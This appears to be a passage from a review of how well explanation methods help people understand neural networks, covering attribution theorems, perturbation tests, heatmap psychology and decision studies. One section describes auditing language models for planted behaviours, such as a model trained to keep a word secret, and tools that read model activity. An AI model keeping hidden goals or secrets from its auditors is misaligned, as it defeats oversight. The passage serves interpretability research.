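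The theorem generalises the comparison of A and B. For any two ways a network might behave near an input, there are two networks, one behaving each way, that have the same attribution. If an auditor's rule uses the attribution to flag networks that are sensitive to a feature, and it flags every sensitive network at least 80% of the time, then it also wrongly flags some insensitive network at least 80% of the time. In this worst case, the auditor does no better than guessing without the attribution.

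The theorem holds only if the feature varies continuously, or at least takes many values, and the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The network must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off. This is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models, for which these attributions are reliable. The theorem shows that misleading networks exist, not that training tends to produce them.

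Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the network's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

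The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, though, and people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time. Colin and colleagues' participants could look for patterns across whole regions and many pictures, which may be why Integrated Gradients still helped them with the leaf images.

A more reliable way to answer a precise question about a network is to change the input and run the network again. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ the distance the feature may move, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $n$ runs at random values of one feature, this method never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive network with a probability of at least

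$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed for a chance of over 90%.

The answer key for Peeky and Stretchy comes from tests that change one factor and keep the rest fixed, so anyone who can generate the animals can find the colour bias without an explanation. Explanations would be more valuable for photographs, where nobody can change one factor alone, but it is also much harder to check whether explanations of photographs are right.

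### What people already know

Schuessler and colleagues invented their animals partly so that participants' prior knowledge would not affect the results. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that this knowledge is part of what makes explanations useful.

Their argument distinguishes predicting what the network will output from judging whether that output is right. An explanation computed from the network can help people predict the output even if they know nothing about the subject, because it contains information about the network. But once they can see the output, the explanation can help them judge whether the output is right only if they have some knowledge of their own. The proof assumes that the network has already made the best prediction it can, so the explanation contains no unused evidence about the true answer.

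Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the network connects this string of letters with sport. Unlike a person, the alien doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't tell whether the network is right to make that connection.

In a bias discovery task, people try to identify what the network relies on, so by this argument the task can work without prior knowledge. But in real use, an explanation often helps because something in it looks wrong, such as snow in a picture of a husky or a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A blue Peeky doesn't look wrong, because the animal is invented. An explanation could therefore do badly with invented animals and still help a radiologist, which is another reason to be careful about assuming that failures carry over to real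 use.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a useful sign that a review was fake. The fake reviews were all about hotels in Chicago, and their writers tended to leave out details such as the street. Someone who saw "Chicago" highlighted would probably have thought the network had made a mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of expectations with 242 people, who judged from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. A simulated AI gave its own answer and highlighted one of the two features. The 106 participants who saw the features labelled only "A" and "B" agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. This gap arose partly because half of the AI's answers were designed to contradict what most people would expect. A more informative comparison involves the 70 people who believed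 that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the AI gave an answer they would expect, they agreed with it 91% of the time if it highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. The explanation changed how readily they accepted the same answer, but the experiment didn't measure whether this made them more accurate.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a formula for how expectations affect what people learn from a heatmap. People start by assuming that the AI will decide as they would. They then compare its heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible class:

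$$P(c \mid \text{heatmap}) \propto P(c)\,\exp\left[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\right]$$

Before seeing the heatmap, a person thought the AI would choose class $c$ with probability $P(c)$. The similarity between the heatmap and the one people would draw for that class is $s_c$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly this similarity counts.

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and people think there is a 70% chance that the AI will label it "toaster". The heatmap's similarity to what they would draw is 0.3 for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. If $\lambda$ is 4, the probability they give to "quill" rises from 30% to 76%. Across 89 photographs, the formula's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86.

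The formula also suggests why heatmaps may be least helpful for unexpected cues. Highlighting on a hospital's tag looks unlike anything people would draw for either class, so the two similarities are about equal and people's beliefs about the output hardly change. They might still notice the tag and wonder about it, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Networks also learn behaviours that no researcher planted. Karvonen and colleagues used an automated investigator to look for odd behaviour in language models, then used its findings to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. One answers questions about the activity, one describes it in words, and the third splits it into labelled patterns.

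An AI agent read a conversation with the model and estimated how likely it was that a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools made the agent more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The researchers got the same result with two models under study and three models as the agent. They also had another AI spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

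The tools changed the agent's answers, but misled it about as often as they helped it. They nearly always described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. One tool explicitly stated that connection for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with earlier tests on planted behaviour, where similar tools had helped. Planted behaviour often looks out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, the word may be active inside the model although nothing in the conversation mentions it. But when a model misreads a function because its inputs are called "max" and "min", the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing looks unusual.

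This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed. In most of the earlier tests, the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas here it had to predict how an edit would affect a known one. Having agents predict the effects of prompt edits on models with planted behaviours would show which difference matters. The earlier benefit was also inconsistent, since in AuditBench such tools helped with one group of models but not with another.

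Other evidence also suggests that success with planted cues may not carry over. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts for training models to give more faithful reasoning, which gained 35 points when the prompt contained a planted hint but only 2 points on more general questions. Transfer from natural behaviour to planted cues looks better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their naturally occurring behaviour, and these models also became better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which they had not trained on.

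A hospital's tag in an image resembles the secret word, because it stands out once someone knows to look for unusual content. The colour bias in Peeky and Stretchy is closer to a natural bias, since every animal has a colour and no single picture looks odd. Subtle planted biases like this one are therefore probably a better guide to natural ones, although nobody has tested this directly.

### Understanding a network and making decisions

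Most people who see an explanation at work want to make a good decision, not to understand a network. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two situations using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal was above a certain fat content. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people gave their own answer, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

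The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Each person who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Giving one's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more with similar meals | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

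People's preferences reversed between the two tasks, but their accuracy did not. The prediction task gave no sign that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes, but people deciding for themselves caught considerably more mistakes with them. These people still trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

People also appeared to answer more accurately with explanations of either kind, getting 74% correct compared with 68% when they saw only the AI's recommendation. This result is less certain because only 19 people saw no explanations, and the analysis seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent.

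Buçinca and colleagues think that attention accounts for the difference between the tasks. People who have to predict the AI must study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. When 11 people thought aloud while deciding, which probably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Eleven people are too few to settle the question, but the account is plausible.

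In later work, including Röber and colleagues' study of house prices, results also depended on the task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used simulated users to find which properties of an explanation matter for which task, then tested the results with real people. Faithfulness mattered when people predicted the AI's output or checked whether it had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. The property that mattered for predicting the effect of a changed input was robustness, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

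Looking for biases in a network is much like looking for a forbidden feature, although Nofshin and colleagues asked about single decisions and Sixt and colleagues asked about the whole network. A benchmark with planted biases is therefore probably more informative about compliance checks than about helping a rejected applicant work out what to change. It also suits auditors better than doctors, because auditors are employed to examine the network and have less reason to skip the explanation.

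People who find a bias may still make a bad decision. In pilots by Sixt and colleagues, people approved a network they knew was biased. A study with the block animals could test this step too, by having participants see an explanation and then classify new animals with the network's advice, including some whose colour leads the network to the wrong answer. If the explanation helps them decide, they should reject bad advice more often than people who have seen only the grid, without rejecting more of the good advice.
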